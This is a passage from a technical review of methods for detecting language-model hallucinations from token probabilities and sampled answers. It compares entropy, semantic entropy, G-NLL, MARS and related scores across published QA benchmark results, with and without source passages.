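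### Entropy and the first token

The scores above use only the probability of the token that the model wrote. Entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have written. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and mean token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the answer. It rewards answers in which the model had one clear favourite at each step.

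Entropy does not depend on which token the model wrote, so it can be low even when sampling picks an unlikely token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and sampling picks another with probability 0.02, the entropy at that position is only 0.10, although the written token has a log-probability of −3.9. Greedy decoding avoids this problem. Entropy also does not distinguish uncertainty between two synonyms from uncertainty between two facts. Because the score is an average, it is subject to dilution. Vashurin and colleagues found that it had a slope of −0.11 against length on the same translation data.

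Computing the entropy exactly requires the whole distribution, but commercial services that return log-probabilities usually give only the few most likely candidates for each token, as Moslonka and Garnier (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They designed their detector to work with about ten candidates per token.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the entropy at a single position. They argue that in a short factual answer, the first token often commits the model to a particular name or value. Their method writes one greedy answer and finds the first content-bearing token, $t^*$, by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It then takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy $H_{t^*}$ of the result.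 First-token confidence is

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H_{t^*}}{\log 100}.$$

The confidence score equals 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all hundred tokens are equally likely. Values in between are easy to misread because they can be high even when the model is undecided. For example, a model split evenly between two names has an entropy of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.85. Even so, the score's AUROC was about the same as that of checking agreement among ten sampled answers.

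A score taken from one position largely avoids the dispute over length. Gabriel and Wang found a weak negative correlation between confidence and answer length (−0.11 to −0.25) because wrong answers tended to be longer. When they controlled for correctness, the correlation nearly disappeared on PopQA but was still about −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

The score does not reflect anything after the first token. A model may put nearly all its probability on "George" as the first token, then split it between George W. Bush and his father. An answer may also open with "The", which the skipping rule, as Gabriel and Wang describe it, would count as content. They warn that the score is unlikely to catch confident errors and that their results may not carry over to long answers.

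### Weighting tokens by their importance

Dividing by length treats every token as equally informative. Soudani and colleagues express the different scores with one formula, $\prod_t p_t^{w_t}$, whose logarithm is $\sum_t w_t \log p_t$. Weights of 1 give the sequence log-probability, and weights of $1/T$ give the generation log-probability. The weights can also be larger for the tokens that carry the meaning.

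TokenSAR, which Duan, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), does this by deleting one token at a time. One of their examples is the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" answers the question, yet an uninformative token such as "of" can contribute most of the uncertainty. In answers to CoQA questions by OPT-13b, an open-weight model, they found that most tokens had little effect on the meaning, and that these tokens together accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

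TokenSAR measures the relevance of token $t$ as

$$R_t = 1 - |g(\text{question and answer},\ \text{the same without token } t)|,$$

where $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 computed by a smaller language model. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights $\tilde R_t$ that sum to 1, and the score is $-\sum_t \tilde R_t \log p_t$.

MARS, by Bakman and colleagues, also takes the question into account, but it deletes whole phrases and asks whether the answer would still be correct. A model trained to grade answers compares the shortened answer with the original and returns a number $o$ near 1 if the deletion made no difference. MARS turns the values of $1-o$ into importance coefficients that sum to 1 and shares each phrase's coefficient equally among its tokens. If $u_t$ is the coefficient of token $t$, its final weight is

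$$w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2}.$$

Half of the total weight is therefore spread evenly, as in ordinary length normalization, and the other half depends on importance. The conversion to coefficients is so steep that a phrase whose $1-o$ is 0.1 above every other phrase's gets practically all of the second half. To save computation, Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their coefficients in one pass.

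An example from Bakman and colleagues illustrates both methods. The question is "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the answer is "Mars is the Red Planet." The probabilities and relevances here are invented. Suppose deleting "Mars" changes the meaning by 0.30, deleting "Red" or "Planet" changes it by 0.09 each, and deleting "is" or "the" changes it by 0.01 each. The total is 0.50, so the TokenSAR weight of "Mars" is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. For MARS, suppose "Mars" is clearly the most important phrase. Its weight is then half of 1/5 plus half of 1, which is also 0.60.

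| Token | Probability | −log p | TokenSAR weight | MARS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Red | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Planet | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The plain average of −log p is 0.18, which suggests a confident answer even though the model gave "Mars" a probability of only 0.5. The weighted scores are 0.42 for TokenSAR and 0.43 for MARS, closer to the 0.69 for "Mars" alone.

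Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three sets of questions answered without a source passage. Replacing equal weights with MARS weights raised the AUROC of the single-answer score in every case, by 0.004 to 0.058, with an average of 0.028. All their baselines divide by answer length, so the comparison doesn't show whether MARS also beats the plain sum of log-probabilities.

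Duan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the benefit of weighting by relevance, though they averaged each score over five sampled answers, so this is not strictly a single-answer test. Across four instruction-tuned models and two datasets, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalized score and 0.675 for the plain sum. In that experiment, weighting by relevance did little more than reverse the loss from dividing by length. Even so, *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, adopts MARS as an improvement on length-normalized likelihood.

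Deleting single tokens also works poorly for names. If a biography mentions Santa Cruz, removing just "Santa" or just "Cruz" barely changes the similarity score, so TokenSAR gives both words little weight even if the place is wrong. Bakman and colleagues masked phrases instead of tokens, which raised the AUROC of the single-answer score on TriviaQA from 0.725 to 0.751 with Llama-2 7B and from 0.753 to 0.780 with Mistral 7B.

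### What happens as answers grow longer

Full sentences can be worded in more ways than short phrases, and the scores are worse at detecting wrong answers in them. Aichberger and colleagues had six models answer the same kinds of questions first in a short phrase and then in a sentence, and a language model judged correctness in both cases. The AUROC of the summed score, averaged over the six models, fell from about 0.72 for phrases to 0.62 for sentences.

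Bakman and colleagues saw similarly weak results on 415 medical questions, many of which needed several sentences of explanation. The length-normalized score had an AUROC of 0.624, and MARS raised it only to 0.629. The subject and the model also differed, so length may not be the only reason.

Paragraphs are harder still, because one paragraph can contain both true and false claims. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset for testing whether token scores can locate the errors. It consists of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 "entities", which are short units of meaning such as a date or a place. GPT-4o labelled each entity using existing true-or-false judgments of the facts in the biographies, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. About 15% of the entities were wrong.

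Yeh and colleagues then ran 17 open-weight models over the biographies and averaged the token scores within each entity. With Llama 3 8B, negative log-probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57. At the cut-off with the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall), negative log-probability flagged 74% of the wrong entities, but only 18% of the entities it flagged were wrong. These figures imply that it flagged about three fifths of the text.

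They conclude that scores based on individual token probabilities flag too much. That is true of their results, but the cut-off is partly responsible. When errors are rare and a score carries little information, flagging nearly everything tends to give the best F1. The AUROC of 0.57 is better evidence that the scores are weak, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six, yet the models were least confident at the start of a sentence and became more confident towards the end. Names were also a problem, because they often got high uncertainty even when they were correct.

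Scores that used more context detected hallucinations better. TokenSAR-style relevance weighting reached an AUROC of 0.67. Focus reached 0.78 by scoring only keywords, adjusting for how rare each word is, and passing uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones. But only 38% of the entities Focus flagged were wrong. It also needs the model's internal attention weights. Using a larger model rarely improved detection.

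ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models supplied the probabilities. A low probability from Llama 3 therefore does not show that ChatGPT also assigned the name a low probability.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by scoring a model's own text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote long answers to 200 prompts from LongFact, a dataset covering 38 subjects. The model then split its answers into individual claims and judged each one against Google search results. This gave 2,394 true claims and 223 false ones. Qin and colleagues kept all the false claims and a random 223 of the true ones.

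One study tested 32 scores, and none reliably separated true claims from false ones better than guessing. Eight used token probabilities: the arithmetic and geometric means, the average of the one, three or five lowest, and the average of the lowest 5%, 10% or 15%. Another eight used token entropies in the same way, but averaged the highest values instead of the lowest. The remaining 16 repeated these calculations using only the tokens that belonged to entities.

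An 8-billion-parameter model makes mistakes as a judge, and wrong labels pull any detector's measured performance towards chance. Label noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. On a larger set of claims labelled in the same way, asking the model whether each claim was true gave a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims) of 69.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure may be somewhat too high, since the same model produced the labels.

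The result contradicts an earlier study, SelfCheckGPT, which found that token probabilities correlate well with factuality. Qin and colleagues argue that they got their result because a claim's probability in a long answer reflects the model's confidence in the wording rather than in the fact. If filler words were the only problem, restricting the scores to entities should have helped, but it did not. Farquhar and colleagues instead break paragraphs into factual claims and write questions about each claim, which turns one long answer into many short ones.

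## Experiments comparing one answer with many sampled answers

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that number alone isn't enough to tell whether the other half belongs to "It's Paris" or to "Rome". One way to find out is to sample several answers to the same question. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, so it is worthwhile only if it detects noticeably more errors. Experiments on open-domain questions have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

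### Predictive entropy and semantic entropy

The simplest score based on several samples is predictive entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. Researchers estimate it by drawing $N$ answers at random and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y^{n} \mid x).$$

With $N = 1$, the estimate is just the negative sequence log-probability of one random answer. The estimate is noisy because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, improbable answers dominate the average. If nine samples each have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth has a probability of one in a million, the estimate is 2.0, compared with 0.69 without the tenth.

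Predictive entropy also treats every wording as a separate answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, corrects for this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

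If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94, and grouping the answers by meaning doesn't change it because all three differ in meaning. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings would still be 0.94, but the first two answers would form a group with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy would be 0.33.

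A smaller language model trained to recognize entailment groups the answers by meaning. It needs the question as well, since "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were right on TriviaQA. With a 30-billion-parameter model, ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83.

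A variant called discrete semantic entropy ignores the token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group, so it works with services that return only text. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, all ten samples will have the same meaning about 35% of the time, and the discrete entropy will be 0 instead of 0.33. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the discrete estimate is too low and adjusts it for meanings that the sample missed. The adjusted score detected wrong answers as well as or better than many leading alternatives.

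### The case for sampling

The best-known evidence for semantic entropy comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested it on 30 combinations of six models and five datasets. The models were chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They answered 400 test questions from each dataset: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They answered without a source passage, in full sentences averaging about 96 characters.

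For each question they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one at 0.1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1 the software samples from the model's own probabilities, though here it first discarded the least likely tokens. Lower values favour the most likely tokens. The answer drawn at 0.1 served as the model's best answer and was the one that GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

They compared semantic entropy with three other methods:

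- **Naive entropy** is predictive entropy with each answer's log-probability divided by its length.
- **P(True)** asks the model to judge itself. The prompt lists the ten sampled answers, then gives the main answer and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "a". Up to 20 solved examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to do the task.
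- **A trained probe**, which they call embedding regression, is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's final hidden state whether the answer will be right. It needs labelled examples.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for the probe. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The discrete variant of semantic entropy did about as well. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy might be smaller for today's models.

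Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

However, the comparison omits an important baseline, the log-probability of a single answer, although Farquhar and colleagues had already generated the low-temperature answer needed to compute it. Naive entropy is not a substitute because it averages over ten random answers, some of which may be unlike the one that GPT-4 marked. The experiment therefore shows that entropy over meanings works better than entropy over strings, but it does not show that using ten answers works better than using one.

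### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL, their summed score for the greedy answer, with five scores that each used ten samples: predictive entropy and semantic entropy, both with and without division by length, and discrete semantic entropy. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP. The six models were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B.

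Aichberger and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to judge both the short-phrase answers and the full sentences, and a word-overlap rule to label the phrases a second time. That makes 18 combinations of model, answer style and label. They also used held-out questions to choose the best of three sampling temperatures for each dataset, which gave the sampling methods some advantage because G-NLL has no settings to tune.

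G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best sampling method, discrete semantic entropy, had 0.707, and plain predictive entropy had the lowest at 0.677. G-NLL beat all five sampling methods in 13 of the 18 combinations, though its lead over the best of them was statistically significant in only five of those 13.

| Results averaged over | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.725 | 0.692 |
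| NQ-Open | 0.669 | 0.671 |
| SVAMP | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Short phrases, word-overlap labels | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, judged by a model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Sentences, judged by a model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

On NQ-Open the two methods tied. On TriviaQA, length-normalized semantic entropy did better than the discrete version and reached 0.708, which halves G-NLL's lead. G-NLL also lost all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the one most like the models people use. Overall, G-NLL did about as well as ten samples, which is still impressive for a score that needs no samples beyond the answer itself.

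The method's performance depended on which answer was scored and on summing the log-probabilities of its tokens rather than averaging them. On TriviaQA, the log-probability of a randomly sampled answer was a clearly worse score than that of the greedy answer, while a wider search for the most probable answer brought only small gains. Dividing G-NLL by the answer's length barely affected results on short phrases but lowered the average AUROC on sentences from 0.617 to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A researcher who tried only the length-normalized score on sentences would reasonably conclude that single answers are useless for detecting hallucinations.

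Aichberger and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why ten samples may be too few to estimate an entropy. If the log-probabilities of a model's answers range from −20 to 0, their bound requires about 3,000 samples to guarantee an estimate of predictive entropy within 0.5 of the true value with 95% confidence. Six samples are enough to estimate the log-probability of the most probable answer equally well if half of the probability belongs to answers whose log-probability is within 0.5 of the highest. These guarantees cover the worst case, so entropy estimates from ten samples can be much more accurate than the bound implies.

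### One token against ten answers

Gabriel and Wang measured confidence using only the first meaningful token of a greedy answer. They tested this first-token confidence on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible and used a larger Qwen model to judge the answers.

The main competing method was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy one. It is closely related to semantic entropy, but it measures support for the greedy answer rather than the spread of meanings across all the samples.

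| Mean AUROC over three models | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement of exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence scored higher than semantic agreement in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two as matched. Some of the difference may arise because semantic agreement can take only eleven values with ten samples. Many right answers therefore tie with wrong ones, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking.

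The two scores also carry much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone. Grouping answers by meaning did only slightly better than checking for identical wording (0.793 against 0.791), probably because there are few ways to paraphrase a very short answer.

The experiment did not include sequence log-probability or P(True), so it can't show whether the first token is a better signal than the whole answer. The sampling temperature was 0.7 throughout and was not tuned.

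### Several answers without their meanings

There is also a middle course, which is to generate several answers but use only their probabilities. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, do this with a score called PRO. They sort the answers by probability and keep the top $K$, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$. The score is

$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}.$$

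This is a lower bound on predictive entropy, because no omitted answer is more probable than $p_K$, so the surprise of each is at least $-\log p_K$. With $K = 1$, PRO is the negative log-probability of the most probable answer. For answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, PRO is 0.69 with one answer, 0.80 with two and 0.94, the exact entropy, with all three. The method discards answers whose probability is below a cut-off, α, and $K$ is the number that remain.

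Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO with five models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the summed log-probability of the most likely answer, 0.646 for the mean log-probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy.

About two thirds of the advantage over a single answer comes from two of the fifteen combinations, Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA and on SciQ. The average gain across the other thirteen is 0.009, and PRO is nearly identical to the single-answer score with the Falcon models. PRO also benefited from a cut-off tuned on 100 labelled questions for each combination, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

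The low result for semantic entropy is weak evidence against it. Nguyen and colleagues generated the ten answers with diverse beam search, which favors probable answers that differ from one another. Semantic entropy is meant to be computed from randomly sampled answers. If the search forces variety even when the model gives most of its probability to one meaning, the spread of meanings doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty.

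### Why the results differ

The studies above differ widely on how much sampling helps, partly because they use different baselines. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat naive entropy by about 0.10. Aichberger and colleagues tested naive entropy under the name length-normalized predictive entropy, and it averaged 0.689, behind both discrete semantic entropy and G-NLL. A method that beats naive entropy therefore may not beat the log-probability of one greedy answer.

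Answer length also matters. Semantic entropy should have its greatest advantage on sentences, because they can be reworded in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on sentences and report an AUROC of 0.790 for the standard version. They found that the discrete version performs similarly, but Aichberger and colleagues found an average AUROC of only 0.606 for the discrete version when they tested sentences on three of the same five datasets. The two experiments used different models and judges, and neither isolates the cause of the gap.

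Researchers also disagree about temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. They warn that a temperature of 1 would have weakened the entropy baselines considerably. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and say that their method is not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Even if that is true of semantic entropy, naive entropy may have performed worse at this temperature, which would exaggerate the benefit of grouping answers by meaning.

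The rule used to label answers as correct can affect how the scores compare. When Nguyen and colleagues made their word-overlap rule stricter for one model on SciQ, the AUROC of the summed log-probability of a single answer rose from 0.726 to 0.823, while the AUROC of semantic entropy barely changed. Unusual wording lowers both an answer's log-probability and its overlap with the reference, so strict overlap rules can make log-probabilities look better at detecting errors than they are.

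Some comparisons are too small to show which method is better. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares semantic entropy with token margin, a score based on the gap between the two likeliest tokens, on 200 TriviaQA questions. Token margin scored higher with Llama 3.2 3B (0.718 to 0.691), and semantic entropy scored higher with Qwen2.5 3B (0.892 to 0.887). But the models, which ran in a compressed form, got only 12 and 5 questions right, and the 95% interval for semantic entropy with Llama runs from 0.499 to 0.859.

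*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review with its own tests on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, concludes that no family of methods is best at both ranking answers and giving calibrated probabilities. For short answers, I think it makes sense to start with the summed log-probability of the greedy answer and switch to a sampling method only if it performs better on the model and questions being used. For sentences, the evidence is too inconsistent to recommend either approach.

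### When every sample agrees

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, plotted semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA and found a large cluster of questions at or near zero, some answered correctly and others incorrectly. A cut-off on semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both score zero.

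Token probabilities can sometimes help detect a hallucination even when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied seven datasets, some with source material and some without. The share of hallucinated answers for which all the samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous open-domain questions, to 99% on financial summaries. For the questions where the samples agreed, they computed a score from the token entropies and the variation in confidence across samples. The median score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets.

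This works because a model can be uncertain about one token and still produce the same answer ten times. If it gives the right name a probability of 0.07 and a wrong one 0.93, ten samples will all give the wrong name almost half the time, but the wrong name's log-probability, −0.07, is still a little lower than for a fact the model is certain of. The difference is small and often doesn't help. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations on which the samples agreed had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

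### What sampling costs

Gabriel and Wang estimate that generation for first-token confidence takes about one eleventh of the compute needed for semantic agreement, which requires a greedy answer and ten samples. G-NLL has the same advantage. PRO does not, because it generates ten answers and saves only the work of comparing their meanings. P(True) needs the ten samples and then another pass through a long prompt.

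Comparing the answers' meanings takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair is checked in both directions, so the worst case is 90 checks. If all ten mean the same thing, comparing each new answer with one member of the group takes only 18. Kuhn and colleagues used a checking model with 1.5 billion parameters and considered the added computation small compared with generating the answers. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the sentence experiments, so each check required a call to another large model.

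Checking long answers requires many more samples. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims, wrote six questions about each claim and sampled three new answers to each question. That is 18 answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography with seven claims. Discrete semantic entropy detected false claims better than P(True) and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They could not compare it with any log-probability score because GPT-4 did not provide log-probabilities at the time.

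## Experiments in which the model is given a passage

In most of the experiments described so far, the models answered from memory. Adding a source passage changes the probabilities that every likelihood score depends on, so a score that detects errors in answers from memory may not detect errors in answers based on a passage.

### What a passage changes

A passage usually leaves the model with fewer plausible continuations. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3 4B in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly switched off random attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one token to another, and selected the 10% of answer tokens whose predictions changed most. With a passage, the eight most probable tokens at these positions still held 95.5% of the probability on SQuAD and 85.1% on CoQA, compared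 with 55.6% on TriviaQA without documents.

A passage also makes correct answers much more common. When Kim and colleagues removed the passages from 5,000 SQuAD questions, average answer quality fell from 0.867 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that fall comes from questions that are ambiguous without their passages, but the effect is still very large.

However, a passage can make a wrong answer probable too. A model that answers by copying can copy the wrong name or date from the passage as easily as the right one. Suppose a paragraph contains two dates and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.95. The wrong date then has a log-probability of −0.05, whereas a guess from memory among twenty equally likely years would have a log-probability of −3.0.

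Kim and colleagues describe such an error on BabiQA, a set of toy questions about short synthetic stories. The model confidently answered "bedroom" when the right answer was "garden". With random attention heads switched off, most versions of the model still answered "bedroom", but a minority answered "garden". They turned this kind of instability into a score and tested it on the half of the answers with the highest sequence probability. On CoQA, 13.6% of these confident answers were wrong. Discarding the less stable half of them reduced the error rate to 7.2%, while discarding the same number by token entropy reduced it only to 10.8%. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better than the new score. So when a model misreads a passage, its internal computation may contain signs of the error that are missing from its output probabilities, but detecting them requires white-box access.

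Some questions can't be answered from the passage. For example, a passage might describe the stands at Old Trafford, Manchester United's stadium, without giving its opening date. When asked when the stadium opened, a model that has learned the date may answer "1910" with high probability. That answer is true but not supported by the passage, so it counts as a hallucination.

The passage can also conflict with the model's memory. In an example from Soudani and colleagues, the model answers "Wembley Stadium" from memory when asked for the name of Manchester United's stadium, but the passage gives the name as "Old Trafford". A high probability for either name doesn't show whether the model took it from the passage or from memory.

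*TrustMargin* (2026) uses log-probabilities to choose between an answer from the model's memory and one from the retrieved passages. It compares the two answers' mean log-probabilities with and without the passages. It also scores each answer with the passages but without the question. A phrase that is still probable without the question may score well because it is prominent in the passages, not because it is the answer.

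### The same scores on different datasets

The simplest way to study the effect of a passage is to run the same score on a dataset that supplies one and on a dataset that doesn't. Kuhn and colleagues did this with OPT-30B, using about 8,000 questions each from CoQA (with passages) and TriviaQA (without). Semantic entropy was worse at finding errors on CoQA (AUROC 0.77) than on TriviaQA (0.83). The model also made fewer errors on CoQA, where its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 50.6% on TriviaQA.

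The samples also varied less on CoQA. When the model was wrong, its ten answers had 1.77 distinct meanings on average, compared with 3.89 on TriviaQA. Even when the model was right on TriviaQA, its answers had slightly more distinct meanings than the wrong ones on CoQA. Counting meanings worked nearly as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on CoQA was only 0.66. This is what one would expect if a passage leads a model to repeat the same mistake.

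Dividing log-probabilities by answer length had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this to the reference answers, which vary in length in CoQA but are nearly all single words or very short phrases in TriviaQA. Dividing by length makes little difference when all the answers are about equally long.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, added Natural Questions without its documents and tested more recent models. They report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as one discards more of the uncertain ones. The table below converts their results for semantic entropy into a share of the gain that a perfect score would achieve over a random one, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The model's accuracy before any rejection is in brackets.

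| Model | TriviaQA, no passage | Natural Questions, no passage | CoQA, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 70% (61.2) | 52% (23.6) | 69% (62.5) |
| Llama 2 | 88% (76.2) | 55% (44.1) | 58% (78.7) |
| OPT 13B | 88% (25.8) | 67% (8.6) | 66% (53.8) |

With LLaMA 13B, accuracy and the share of the possible gain were both nearly the same on TriviaQA and CoQA. With the other two models, semantic entropy did much better on TriviaQA than on CoQA. But it did no better on Natural Questions than on CoQA, although the models answered Natural Questions from memory. Scores on the two datasets without passages differ about as much as scores on TriviaQA and CoQA, so the lower scores on CoQA can't simply be attributed to the passage.

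Some of the difference may come from the labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the answers and checked 99 of its judgments by hand on each dataset. Its judgments matched the human labels on 98.0% of the TriviaQA answers but only 90.9% of the CoQA answers. The noisier labels would make any detector look worse on CoQA.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested many more scores on CoQA and TriviaQA under one protocol. CoQA documents averaged 406 tokens and TriviaQA inputs 19, but the reference answers averaged about four tokens in both. Sequence probability was the second-best method on CoQA with Mistral 7B, and it usually beat the entropy-based scores. Methods that compare several sampled answers did well on both datasets. Sequence probability therefore still seems to be of some use for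 short answers when the model is given a passage.

Answer length has a clearer effect. Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs from all their tasks by length and measured how much discarding uncertain outputs raised average quality, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Sequence probability scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on outputs of more than 210. A method based on entailment between sampled answers scored about the same on both groups (0.64 and 0.63). However, the longest and shortest outputs came from different tasks, so the kind of task may explain part of the difference.

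Kim and colleagues used the same scale in a comparison that includes SQuAD. Each cell below gives the result for sequence probability, then for semantic entropy with ten samples.

| Model | TriviaQA, no passage | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.47 |
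| Mistral 7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

Kim and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values across datasets, but semantic entropy and sequence probability can be compared within a dataset. On TriviaQA and CoQA, semantic entropy with ten samples was barely better than sequence probability. On SQuAD, it was clearly better with three of the four models. Answer length is a plausible reason, because the median answer from Qwen3 4B was 18 tokens long on SQuAD and 4 on the other two datasets. The model may have put the copied span in a sentence, which lowers the sequence probability. Mean token entropy also beat sequence probability on SQuAD with the same three models, and with Llama 2 it scored 0.68 against 0.18.

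The SQuAD results also vary widely between models. On the same questions and passages, sequence probability scored 0.18 with Llama 2 and 0.65 with Mistral. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that the score fails on extractive questions or that it works quite well, depending on the model.

Comparisons between datasets confound the presence of a passage with other differences, such as the difficulty of the questions and the length of the answers. Difficulty matters because the mix of errors changes as a model becomes more accurate. If a passage eliminates mistakes caused by ignorance, the remaining ones may be mostly misreadings, which are harder to detect. The AUROC can then fall even though the passage has made the system more reliable. To separate these effects, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without a passage.

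### The same questions with and without documents

In a small experiment on SQuAD, Kim and colleagues compared their stability score with sequence probability, with and without the passages. The stability score trailed by 0.034 with the passages and by 0.054 without them. Only the gap without passages was statistically significant, which they interpret as evidence that their score works better when the answer comes from the text. But the two gaps differ by only 0.02 and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence is weak.

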